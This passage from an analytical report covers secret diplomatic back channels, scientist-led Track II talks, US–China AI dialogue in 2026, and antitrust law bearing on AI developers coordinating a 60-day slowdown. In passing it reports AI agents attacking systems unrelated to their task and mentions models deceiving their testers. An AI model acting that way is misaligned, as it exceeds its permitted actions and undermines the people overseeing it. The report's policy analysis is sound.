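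Other channels kept the peace process going. Pruitt describes one in which Gerry Adams, the leader of the IRA's political wing, talked to John Hume, a moderate nationalist politician. Hume talked to Irish officials, who talked to British ones. The public knew about some of these conversations, but not that the participants were passing messages between Adams and the British officials. The IRA declared a ceasefire in August 1994, and most of the parties in Northern Ireland reached the Good Friday Agreement in 1998.

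### Nuclear talks in Oman

The US and Iran have had no diplomatic relations since 1980. Sultan Qaboos of Oman offered to bring them together, and his envoy, Salem al-Ismaily, first helped free three American hikers whom Iran had imprisoned. This gave Washington some evidence that he had influence in Tehran.

American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman in July 2012 and again in March 2013. At the second meeting, William Burns, the US deputy secretary of state, told the Iranians that his government was prepared to explore letting them enrich some uranium under strict limits. This was the most valuable position he could reveal, because the US and its partners had demanded for years that Iran stop enriching.

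The talks sped up after Iran elected Hassan Rouhani as president that June. The US was also negotiating with Iran publicly, alongside five other powers, but did not tell these partners about the secret channel until the autumn. In early November, the French foreign minister openly criticized a draft agreement, and the negotiators had to revise it. Iran and the six powers reached an interim agreement on 24 November 2013, and reporters revealed the Omani channel the same day.

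A full agreement followed in 2015. It faced strong opposition in the US Congress, and the Senate had not ratified it as a treaty, so President Trump could withdraw from it on his own authority in 2018. The back-channel negotiators had found terms that both governments could accept, but they could not bind the next American government to them.

### Why Oslo did not last

The secret talks in Norway between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) went further than any of these channels, because they replaced formal negotiations instead of preparing for them. Israel sent two professors to the first five meetings, which made the contact easy to disown, and officials to the last seven. By August 1993, the two sides had agreed to recognize each other and drafted a plan for limited Palestinian self-government.

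They postponed the hardest questions, including borders, refugees, Jerusalem and Israeli settlements. Some negotiators believed that dealing with easier matters first would build trust, but the delay gave opponents on both sides time to organize. An Israeli extremist assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin in November 1995, and Hamas continued its suicide bombings. The government Israel elected the following year suspended troop withdrawals that its predecessor had agreed to.

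The negotiators relied on secrecy throughout. Of the six main agreements they reached between 1993 and 1995, five involved both open and secret talks. In Stockholm, a secret group drafted a settlement of the questions postponed in the other talks, finishing days before Rabin's death. At the time, neither side thought it could publish the draft.

Wanis-St. John concludes that back channels are useful for an early breakthrough but become harmful if leaders keep depending on them. Secret talks provoke opposition from the groups they exclude. That opposition makes open talks harder, so leaders turn to secret talks again. He doesn't claim that this cycle alone explains the return to violence, and one conflict is not enough to show how much it contributed.

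Pruitt reaches a similar conclusion by comparing Oslo with Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland's back channels operated for nine years before formal negotiations began, and brought most of the armed groups into those negotiations. Voters then approved the agreement in a referendum. The Oslo talks took ten months and involved far fewer people. The two conflicts differed in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that negotiators should use a back channel to find out whether an agreement is possible and leave the final terms to a larger group.

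### Misunderstandings, exclusion and leaks

A hypothetical remark can turn into an offer by the time it reaches a leader. In late 1962, the US and the Soviet Union were negotiating a nuclear test ban and disagreed about how many inspections each could make per year. Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that an American ambassador, Arthur Dean, had privately told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Khrushchev offered two or three. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten.

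Khrushchev later complained about this to Norman Cousins, an American editor who was carrying private messages between them. He said he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections, and then the Americans had made him look foolish by asking for more. The treaty the two countries signed in 1963 didn't cover underground tests, which were the reason for inspections. There were many other obstacles to a full ban, but the misunderstanding made Khrushchev less willing to make another concession. If an American official wondered aloud whether 30 days might be enough, D's government could make the same mistake.

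It can also be unclear whom a messenger represents. During the Cuban crisis, a Soviet intelligence officer discussed possible terms with John Scali, an American television reporter. The White House took these terms as a signal from Khrushchev, but Soviet records that became available decades later indicate that Moscow had not authorized the officer to propose anything.

Rivals can use a second channel to check whether the first is reliable. During the Oslo talks, Israel asked the Egyptian president, Hosni Mubarak, to find out whether the PLO's negotiator was accurately representing its leader, Yasser Arafat. A second channel also keeps the parties in touch if a leak closes the first.

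However, more channels mean more people who could leak, and they allow what Wanis-St. John calls "channel shopping". The Palestinian negotiator Saeb Erekat accused the Israelis of secretly going to his colleague Ahmed Qurei whenever they disliked Erekat's answers in the open talks. Similarly, if the US Treasury hinted at 60 days and the State Department at 30, China could go to whichever department gave the answer it preferred.

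The people who have to carry out an agreement can cause trouble if nobody consults them. The Israeli army wasn't part of the first secret talks in Norway. One Palestinian negotiator said it took a harder line when it joined the later ones. Another negotiator worried that the secret understandings weren't properly reaching the large official teams that had to work out the details.

A secret US–Chinese deal on a 60-day delay would soon have this problem. The officials negotiating it might not know which experiments A could continue safely, or how long outside testers would need. A's managers would learn of the deal after both governments had staked their prestige on it, and could then lobby Congress to stop it.

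### The channels nobody hears about

Wanis-St. John points out that researchers can study a secret negotiation only if they know it took place. Participants often write about their successes, but they have much less reason to publicize a failure, especially if they may need the same contact again.

Suppose governments open 40 back channels and ten lead to an agreement. If historians learn about nine of the successes and six of the failures, they will see agreements in 60% of the cases they know about, when the true rate is 25%.

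Every signed agreement between Israel and the PLO up to 2006 involved a back channel, but that doesn't show how often back channels lead to agreements. Leaks expose some failed back channels too, which reduces the bias toward successes, though nobody knows by how much.

One failure that did become public began among scientists. In 1967, two Frenchmen, Raymond Aubrac and Herbert Marcovitch, carried messages from Washington to North Vietnam. Their American contact was Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. Aubrac was an old friend of the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, so the messages reached the right person. But American aircraft bombed Hanoi shortly before they were due to return, and North Vietnam refused to let them in. The effort collapsed that October.

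### Scientists as go-betweens

The men had become involved through the Pugwash Conferences, which since 1957 have brought together scientists from rival countries to discuss nuclear weapons and other dangers. Pugwash is an early example of Track II, meaning unofficial talks among experts or former officials. Participants speak for themselves and can't make commitments for their governments, though many report back to them.

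Unofficial (Track II) talks are a poor way to learn what a government would accept, but a good way to develop proposals it could accept. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed, automatic earthquake detectors in each country to record nuclear tests. Khrushchev included the idea in his proposal to Kennedy that December. The detectors would have reduced the need for foreign inspectors, but the two governments did not agree to install any.

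In May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic monitoring stations near each country's main nuclear test site. At the time, the Reagan administration maintained that it couldn't reliably verify a complete test ban. By July, American seismologists had installed equipment near the Soviet site in Kazakhstan and were recording there.

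The Soviet government had stopped nuclear testing the previous year and wanted to show that others could check this. When it resumed testing in 1987, the Americans had to turn off their instruments during the tests, so the scientists could record only what the Soviet leadership was willing to reveal. But the project showed that American equipment could operate deep inside the Soviet Union. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites in an official experiment, which helped them make progress on arms control.

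### Sharing locks with an enemy

Rivals sometimes have an interest in making each other's weapons safer. In the early 1960s, the US developed electronic locks, called permissive action links, to prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. An unauthorized Soviet launch could have started a war that neither government wanted, so the US was safer if the Soviets had locks too.

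*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) draws on research by Jeffrey Ding (2024) to explain why the US shared the basic lock designs. Both countries clearly benefited from preventing accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. American officials could share some of this openly, and in December 1962 the Pentagon's senior lawyer, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech.

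After the attacks of September 2001, American officials considered offering Pakistan such locks but decided against it, partly for legal reasons. Pakistani officials also suspected that American equipment might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

Sharing the locks was easier than agreeing on a delay would be. The US did not need a match first, because Soviet locks made Americans safer whatever else the Soviets did. By contrast, A would lose 60 days if it waited and D didn't, so it will wait only if D does too. But developers could share some things without a match, such as a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its testers, provided that the method doesn't also help make models more capable.

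### What AI researchers can discuss

Scientists have set up a Track II channel for AI as well. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Chinese and Western researchers together since October 2023. Participants include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, who posed the millionaires' problem.

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants called for several limits on AI, including a rule that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The rule is close to what A to D are considering, but the call for it was a public statement by individuals. The statement showed that prominent scientists in both countries would endorse such a limit, but not whether either government would enforce one, or on what conditions.

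Bucknall and colleagues examined which technical subjects rivals could safely work on together. They considered whether cooperation might make AI more capable in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give someone an opportunity for sabotage:

| Subject | What makes it easier | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Many methods only confirm what a country has already declared | Inspectors could learn about hardware and security, or a rival could build in a way to fake compliance |
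| Shared protocols and standards | They mostly write down what everyone already knows | Countries could push for standards that favor their own companies |
| Shared computers and research software | Everyone could build on the same tools | A rival could use them to build stronger models, or tamper with them |
| Tests of what models can do | Tests for false or biased answers reveal few secrets | Techniques that bring out a model's full abilities could help a rival, and tests of cyberattack skills could expose secrets |

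The researchers judged verification and protocols to be easier subjects than the other two. They based this on reasoning rather than measurement, and several of them have a stake in the subject. Two work at the Safe AI Forum, which organizes the Dialogues, and Bengio is also an author.

American and Chinese experts could discuss the wording of the 60-day delay fairly safely, including what counts as a much stronger model and when the 60 days begin. Discussing what the outside testers should do during those 60 days would be riskier, because a good test for dangerous abilities can also be a guide to developing them. Experts could therefore settle the rule in a Track II meeting and let each country design its most sensitive tests separately.

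The scientists would have existing ties to build on. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Their governments have cooperated much less, though officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

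The two governments returned to the subject in May 2026, when President Trump visited China. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement that the two countries would hold official talks.

On 20 September, shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he made the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept export controls on computer chips out of the discussion. Leaving out chips was sensible if he wanted a quick answer, since the two countries disagree about them much more than about the value of a warning.

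The U.S. and Chinese governments' public and private positions did not entirely match. *‘Under human control’* (Business Times, 2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards on AI at the summit while Trump resisted restrictions. But *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two sides had just held an AI dialogue even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Leaders who use back channels often reject in public what they discuss in private, but these talks were official and the press knew about them. It is not publicly known whether the two governments also have a secret channel on AI.

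On the last day of the summit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that it seemed to have produced no formal agreement on AI. Within hours, the White House announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua confirmed both the next day in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

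China's account of the leaders' talks went further. In that account, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

The agreement itself was more modest. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the wording from both governments, which promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up the incident channel. They did not promise to work together to prevent misuse. The two versions differ only slightly. The White House described a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, that would meet again by November, while China's State Council described an AI dialogue that would meet again in November.

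This makes the agreement fairly well documented, but those announcements don't define an incident or name the officials who would handle a report. Bucknall and colleagues had suggested a common definition of an AI incident as a good subject for cooperation, and the channel will need one. Otherwise, one government could report every serious software failure while the other reported only those that crossed a border.

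An incident channel also serves a different purpose from the question about D. It lets a government warn its rival that something has already gone wrong, whereas the American official wants to know what China would do if the United States held back. Nothing either government has published about these talks answers this. She could ask in the dialogue, but if she wants to be able to deny having asked, she will need a less visible way to reach her counterpart.

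## The 2026 slowdown statements and competition law

In September 2026, the heads of four AI developers publicly answered a question much like the one that A, B, C and D would ask in confidence, and six days later some of their customers sued them.

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. Progress had sped up sharply since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He proposed three steps:

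1. Every leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever the others did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult and would need the government's support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

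Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed agreement with Dario Amodei's call to slow down on the same day his essay appeared, according to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026). *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) dates Altman's reply to the day after the essay, but that article itself appeared on the evening of 12 September, so the Associated Press must be right.

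Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI would not wait for Congress and that pacing did not mean stopping (reported in Constantin's *Sam Altman*, 2026). On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

### A match on evaluators but not on pace

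Under Anthropic's plan, as Constantin describes it, the evaluators work in the company's offices with their own badges and laptops, and are free to publish their findings. Altman called the evaluators a great idea and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Two of the largest developers committed to the same measure within a day, without any cryptography.

This was possible because Anthropic's promise had no conditions. Its adoption threshold for evaluators was 1, so it had no position to hide, and speaking first gave OpenAI a reason to follow. The slowdown itself is the kind of measure that a developer will accept only if its rivals do, and the public statements did much less for it:

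| | Outside evaluators | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| What the measure is | Ongoing, employee-like access for a team such as METR | "Adequate time" to make models safe |
| Who promised it in September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Nobody |
| What it depends on | Nothing, in Anthropic's case | The other developers, and probably the government |

Amodei did not say how many days would be adequate, which models he meant, or what a developer would have to stop doing in the meantime. Musk replied only "Dario is right", which could refer to any of the three steps. If the four companies had entered these statements into a private set intersection, they would have found no match on pace, because none of them had named a measure.

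Lehane's remark also makes it harder to know how much the public statements achieved. If the companies had been in contact for weeks, Amodei may have had a good idea of what OpenAI and Google would say before he published. The companies have not published what they discussed.

Some critics doubted that Amodei should be the one to call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If everyone slows down together, the leader gives up less than its rivals because it keeps its lead. Amodei himself presented this as a benefit, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work and let them keep their commercial advantage.

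In November, Amodei (2026) was more specific. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The 60-day delay that A to D are considering is at the lower end of that range. Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

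He addressed this proposal to legislators. It shows that Anthropic would accept such a wait if a law imposed it on everyone, but not whether it would accept one by private agreement with three rivals, or what it would do if one of them refused.

### Anthropic speeds up

On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. Anthropic did not immediately comment.

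This finding does little to distinguish a conditionally willing developer from an unwilling one that wants to look responsible, because both would behave this way. The behavior looks like hypocrisy, but it is consistent with what Amodei promised. He had committed to evaluators unconditionally and to a slower pace only as part of a joint effort, which did not exist yet.

The timing also limits what METR's study can show. The study used data from mid-August to late October, starting almost a month before the essay, and compared Anthropic's speed with the previous year's. Anthropic could have slowed slightly after 12 September and still be moving twice as fast as in 2025.

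METR could make the estimate only because Anthropic had invited it to examine internal data and interview employees. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. In his November essay, Amodei acknowledged that a company leading the field can influence others to adopt safer practices but also makes everyone go faster.

### What the Sherman Act prohibits

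Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A company that slows down entirely on its own does not violate it, because there is no agreement. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts judge agreements by one of two standards:

- **Illegal per se.** Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without asking whether they did any good.
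- **The rule of reason.** Courts weigh most other agreements' benefits to competition against the harm.

Felstead thinks a coordinated pause may be the most useful safety measure available to AI developers. But he warns that a court could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output, which is a classic violation of competition law.

He finds a similar problem in OpenAI's charter. The company promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that rival and start helping it. OpenAI can stop competing without the rival's involvement, but to help, it presumably needs the rival's consent, and then the two have an agreement.

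In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the country's big carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled without a trial. Pollution controls would have protected the public, whereas the technology A to D would be delaying might endanger it, but in both cases rivals agree not to outdo one another for a while.

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, claiming that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court answered that defendants cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would be making an argument close to the engineers' if they defended an agreement to slow down by saying that competing at full speed would lead somebody to build something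 dangerous.

A to D could instead defend their delay by arguing that outside testing makes AI more trustworthy and so attracts more customers, a benefit to competition that a court can consider under the rule of reason. They would also have to show that they could not get this benefit from a less restrictive arrangement, such as testing without a delay.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, and that this makes the subscriptions worth less. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs are in Florida and California.

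Cartel cases usually depend on leaked emails or a participant who confesses. Here, the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes how they turn the events of that week into a contract:

| Date | Event | Role in the plaintiffs' case |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei's essay | An offer |
| 12 September | Altman's reply | Acceptance |
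| 12 September | Amodei's request for a waiver | Evidence that the companies saw the legal risk |
| 14 September | Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one | Evidence of intent |
| 15 September | Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work | Confirmation |

The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake, and they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. The Supreme Court has protected such joint lobbying since 1961, even when the lobbyists want a law that would hurt their competitors.

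The companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment the day after the filing. No ruling in the case appears to have been reported by early December 2026, so whether the statements amount to an agreement remains an open question.

*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) helps the plaintiffs. In 1934, the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on cinemas that showed films later in their run. Each letter listed all eight recipients. The distributors mostly complied, and there was no direct evidence that they had discussed it with one another. The Supreme Court decided that it didn't need such evidence to find a conspiracy, because each distributor knew that the plan depended on everyone and went along with it.

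But the distributors had changed their contracts, whereas the AI companies' statements about pace don't make clear what any of them agreed to do. Their one specific promise, to admit evaluators, doesn't restrict anything that subscribers buy. METR's finding embarrassed Anthropic politically but may help it in court, because the plaintiffs have to show that the supposed agreement harmed them or is about to. That is difficult if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before.

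A confidential match on a 60-day delay would be much more specific, so it would lack this defense. It could also be expensive. Suppose 40 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a court decides that the delay made two months of service worth 5% less. Together, they would have lost $80 million. The plaintiffs in *Buist* want treble damages, which would triple this to $240 million. Under American law, plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the four developers.

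### Who wants a waiver?

Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between developers, or at least to make them possible by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI could begin its work without an exemption.

They may disagree less than the lawsuit implies. Developers already cooperate in some ways without a waiver. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models, though Felstead suspects that legal worries kept them from including unreleased ones. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. An agreement on the speed of development is much harder to defend than shared testing. Even Amodei's waiver might not cover such an agreement,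 since permission to discuss a delay doesn't include permission to agree on one.

The Trump administration was hostile. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. It described the exemption as broad, although Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and spoke of a "conspiracy". Axios reported in December that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

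Opponents of corporate power were just as suspicious. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse but also proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

Some members of Congress supported an exemption before Amodei asked for one. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill in July that would let AI developers share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. That exemption had not become law when the plaintiffs filed *Buist*, and they cite its absence. An exemption for sharing information about threats would not protect A to D if they agreed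 to wait 60 days.

Most competition lawyers seem to prefer something less than an exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of experts about an exemption, and most opposed it but wanted guidance from the agencies. One worried about companies that had used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

In 1980, makers of plastic electrical conduit tried to get their product into an American fire-safety code. Steel producers filled the meeting with 230 new members to vote against it. They had raised safety concerns about plastic conduit, but they also wanted to keep a competitor out. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1988.

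Another panelist objected to asking the agencies to weigh safety against competition at all, because of the *Professional Engineers* ruling and because the agencies might then be asked to weigh other social goals too. That panelist still favored guidance, which officials can change more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

Felstead would accept legislation or guidance. The routes under discussion differ in how much they would help A to D:

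| Route | Protection | Would it cover a 60-day delay? |
|---|---|---|
| New exemption from Congress | Makes the named conduct lawful | Only if Congress names it |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts must use the rule of reason, and registered ventures pay only actual damages | No, because it excludes agreements that restrict output; Felstead would amend it |
| New guidelines from the agencies | Companies learn how officials would judge a type of agreement | Perhaps, but subscribers could still sue |
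| Business review letter | The Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a specific plan | Perhaps, but subscribers could still sue |

The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who later became chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), voted against the withdrawal. Felstead took his vote as a sign that the FTC might write new guidelines.

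A business review letter suits a small group with a specific plan. Developers A to D could describe their matching method and the proposed delay without revealing whether any of them would accept it. But the Justice Department normally publishes requests once it has answered them, so the developers would lose what Cashman calls attempt privacy. The public would know that the four had considered a delay and would watch to see whether one followed.

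### How the law might treat a confidential match

No court has ruled on rivals who use cryptography, a mediator or a sealed machine to find out whether they agree on a safety measure. The analysis below applies older cases to A through D by analogy, and a court could disagree with it.

Exchanges of private plans between rivals raise concerns under competition law because the rivals can use what they learn to coordinate. A secure protocol reduces this exchange to almost nothing. If developers A, B, C and D run the AND function and get "no match", a willing developer learns only that at least one of the others refused, whereas a meeting between their lawyers would probably have revealed much more.

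However, landlords who used RealPage's software faced antitrust claims even though they could follow its rent recommendations without seeing their rivals' figures. The American company based those recommendations on private information about rents and leases from competing landlords. In 2023, a federal judge in Tennessee let the main claims in a class action go forward, giving particular weight to the fact that each landlord handed over its private data knowing that its competitors would do the same. He applied the rule of reason rather than treating the alleged conduct as automatically illegal.

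The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and reached a proposed settlement with the company in November 2025. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using rivals' current private data to recommend rents. It also agreed that any private data used to train its models would be at least 12 months old.

Like the landlords, developers A to D would pool private information, knowing that their rivals were doing the same, and would receive a result that affects how they compete. RealPage held the landlords' pooled data, whereas with secure multiparty computation nobody would hold the developers' data. This removes the risk that an intermediary misuses or leaks it, but the judge's reasoning was about what the landlords knew and did. The 12-month rule would not help either, because a developer's position from last year is a poor guide to what it would accept now.

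A comparison is *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), in which hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had licensed the same pricing software. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled for the hotels and the software company. The plaintiffs had dropped their claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential information, and a hotel does not join a conspiracy just by buying the same product as a competitor.

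The size of the group matters too. Guidance that American agencies issued in 1996 and withdrew in 2023 protected surveys of prices and wages in health care if a third party ran them, the data was more than three months old, at least five providers took part and none of them supplied more than a quarter of any figure. Four developers would have been too few to meet these conditions, and their small number also makes it hard to hide their positions from one another when the result is "no match".

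### When the result is itself an agreement

Keeping the inputs private doesn't protect the developers legally if the output is an unlawful agreement. In the signature method, each board signs a promise to wait 60 days if the other three have signed. Once the protocol releases the four signatures, the competitors have a written contract to delay their products.

Binding answers discourage a developer from entering a false yes just to learn what the others would do, but the signed answers would also give a plaintiff strong evidence in a competition case. If the developers make the answers non-binding to satisfy their lawyers, any of them can enter a false yes without committing to anything, so a match is weaker evidence that they share an interest.

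They would not gain much legal safety in return. In *Interstate Circuit*, the distributors had signed nothing with one another. If all four developers saw "match" on Monday and each decided on Tuesday to wait 60 days, a judge would probably doubt that they had decided independently.

A failed match is safer, because section 1 applies to agreements, not attempts. But the FTC can challenge an invitation to collude under a different law. In 2004, the head of Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, told investors on a conference call that his company would stop undercutting its only rival, but would resume the price war if the rival did not cooperate. The FTC accused Valassis of inviting collusion, without claiming that the rival had accepted, and Valassis settled in 2006.

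A's public letter offering to wait if everyone else does would carry some of this risk, though the FTC might well not act against it because it concerns safety rather than prices. A confidential protocol still has an advantage, since only developers who have made the same offer receive A's.

### The go-between as a hub

A mediator can connect competitors in an unlawful agreement without setting prices or selling anything. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The mediator is the hub, its dealings with each company are the spokes, and the understanding among the companies is the rim. Without a rim, there are only separate agreements, which courts treat much more leniently.

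In the closest case, from the 1990s, Toys "R" Us wanted manufacturers to stop selling warehouse clubs the same toys that it sold. The manufacturers liked having the clubs as customers, and each was willing to restrict its sales only if its competitors did too. Toys "R" Us passed their assurances on to one another. The FTC found that the manufacturers had conspired with one another through the retailer, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2000.

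Each manufacturer was willing to act if the others did, and the retailer did what an ideal go-between is supposed to do. That condition was important evidence of the rim, the agreement among the manufacturers, because a manufacturer that would have acted alone would not have needed to hear about the others. Every matching method in which A says "yes, if B, C and D do" produces the same kind of evidence.

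This casts doubt on *Coordinated Pausing*'s suggestion that separate agreements with the Frontier Model Forum might avoid some competition law problems. They might do so if each developer would honor its agreement whatever the others did. But if each signs only because the others are signing, the arrangement looks a lot like the toy arrangement.

Toys "R" Us wanted to protect itself from cheaper shops, while a mediator for AI developers would want to prevent a disaster. This difference in motive could affect whether a court finds the agreement reasonable, but it probably would not affect whether the court finds that an agreement existed.

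An evaluator could reduce the risk by giving all four developers the same facts about their models and leaving each to decide what to do. Or the developers could instead use the protocol to ask whether each would support a law requiring a 60-day wait. If they matched, they could lobby for it together. The *Buist* plaintiffs accept that companies may do this, and a wait that Congress imposes is not an agreement between competitors. While lobbying, the developers would have to take care not to start the delay early by mutual understanding.

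### Erased records

Many of the methods for keeping positions secret end by destroying the records of them. A sealed machine erases the developers' statements, and a law firm shreds the offers that did not lead to a deal. But American companies must keep relevant records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even before a court orders them to. After *Buist*, developers discussing a joint delay could hardly claim they did not expect a lawsuit.

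In 2023, a judge in the same federal district found that Google had not kept employee chat messages that it should have saved for a competition case. He later told the jury it could assume that the missing messages would have hurt Google. A to D might face a similar instruction if their machine deleted the only record of what they told it.

It would be safer for each developer to keep its own statement under its lawyers' control and for the go-between to keep nothing. The other developers still could not read the statement, but a plaintiff might if a judge ordered the developer to hand it over. A company therefore cannot promise its board that its position will stay secret.

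### Nobody to ask in Brussels

An American waiver would not apply in Europe, where all four developers presumably have customers. EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It allows some that bring enough benefits, but the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin points out. Companies must now judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and the authorities may later disagree. The Commission offers a soft safe harbor to competitors who set standards together, but only for sustainability standards.

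The Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions. When Amodei published his first essay, nobody had asked it for permission to coordinate on AI.

The European Commission has punished companies for agreeing to hold back technology, even when the agreement did not involve prices. In 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement. The carmakers were allowed to develop the technology together, but agreeing to limit its use broke competition law.

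The EU's top court has also dealt with a computerized hub. The operator of Eturas, a Lithuanian system for booking holidays, sent travel agencies a message that it was capping online discounts at 3%. In 2016, the court decided that an agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have joined in, unless it objected publicly, reported the plan to the authorities or produced other evidence that it had stayed out. To be certain of staying out of trouble in Europe, D might therefore have to tell somebody that it had refused, as well as entering a secret no.

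## From a discovered match to a measure carried out

Suppose all four developers enter yes, and the protocol announces a match on the 60-day delay. They now know that they were all willing when they answered, but no delay has started. They still need written terms that engineers can follow, approval from people who can commit each company, a way to check on one another, and a plan for what to do if somebody cheats.

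### What counts as holding a model back

The developers should settle most of the wording before they run the protocol, or they may say yes to different things. For the 60-day delay, the drafters have to answer at least four questions:

- When do the 60 days start? It could be the end of training or the first day any employee uses the model. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, reproduces a chart in which METR dated Anthropic's internal models by when most employees could use them.
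- How much stronger is "much stronger"? If the limit is 5 points on some capability index, D could finish three models in a row, each 4 points above the one before, and never wait. The drafters can prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed the delay. D's second model would then be 8 points ahead and would have to wait.
- What counts as helping to build the next model? Writing its training code obviously does. Producing its training data or grading its answers probably should too, but an engineer might also just ask the new model for advice.
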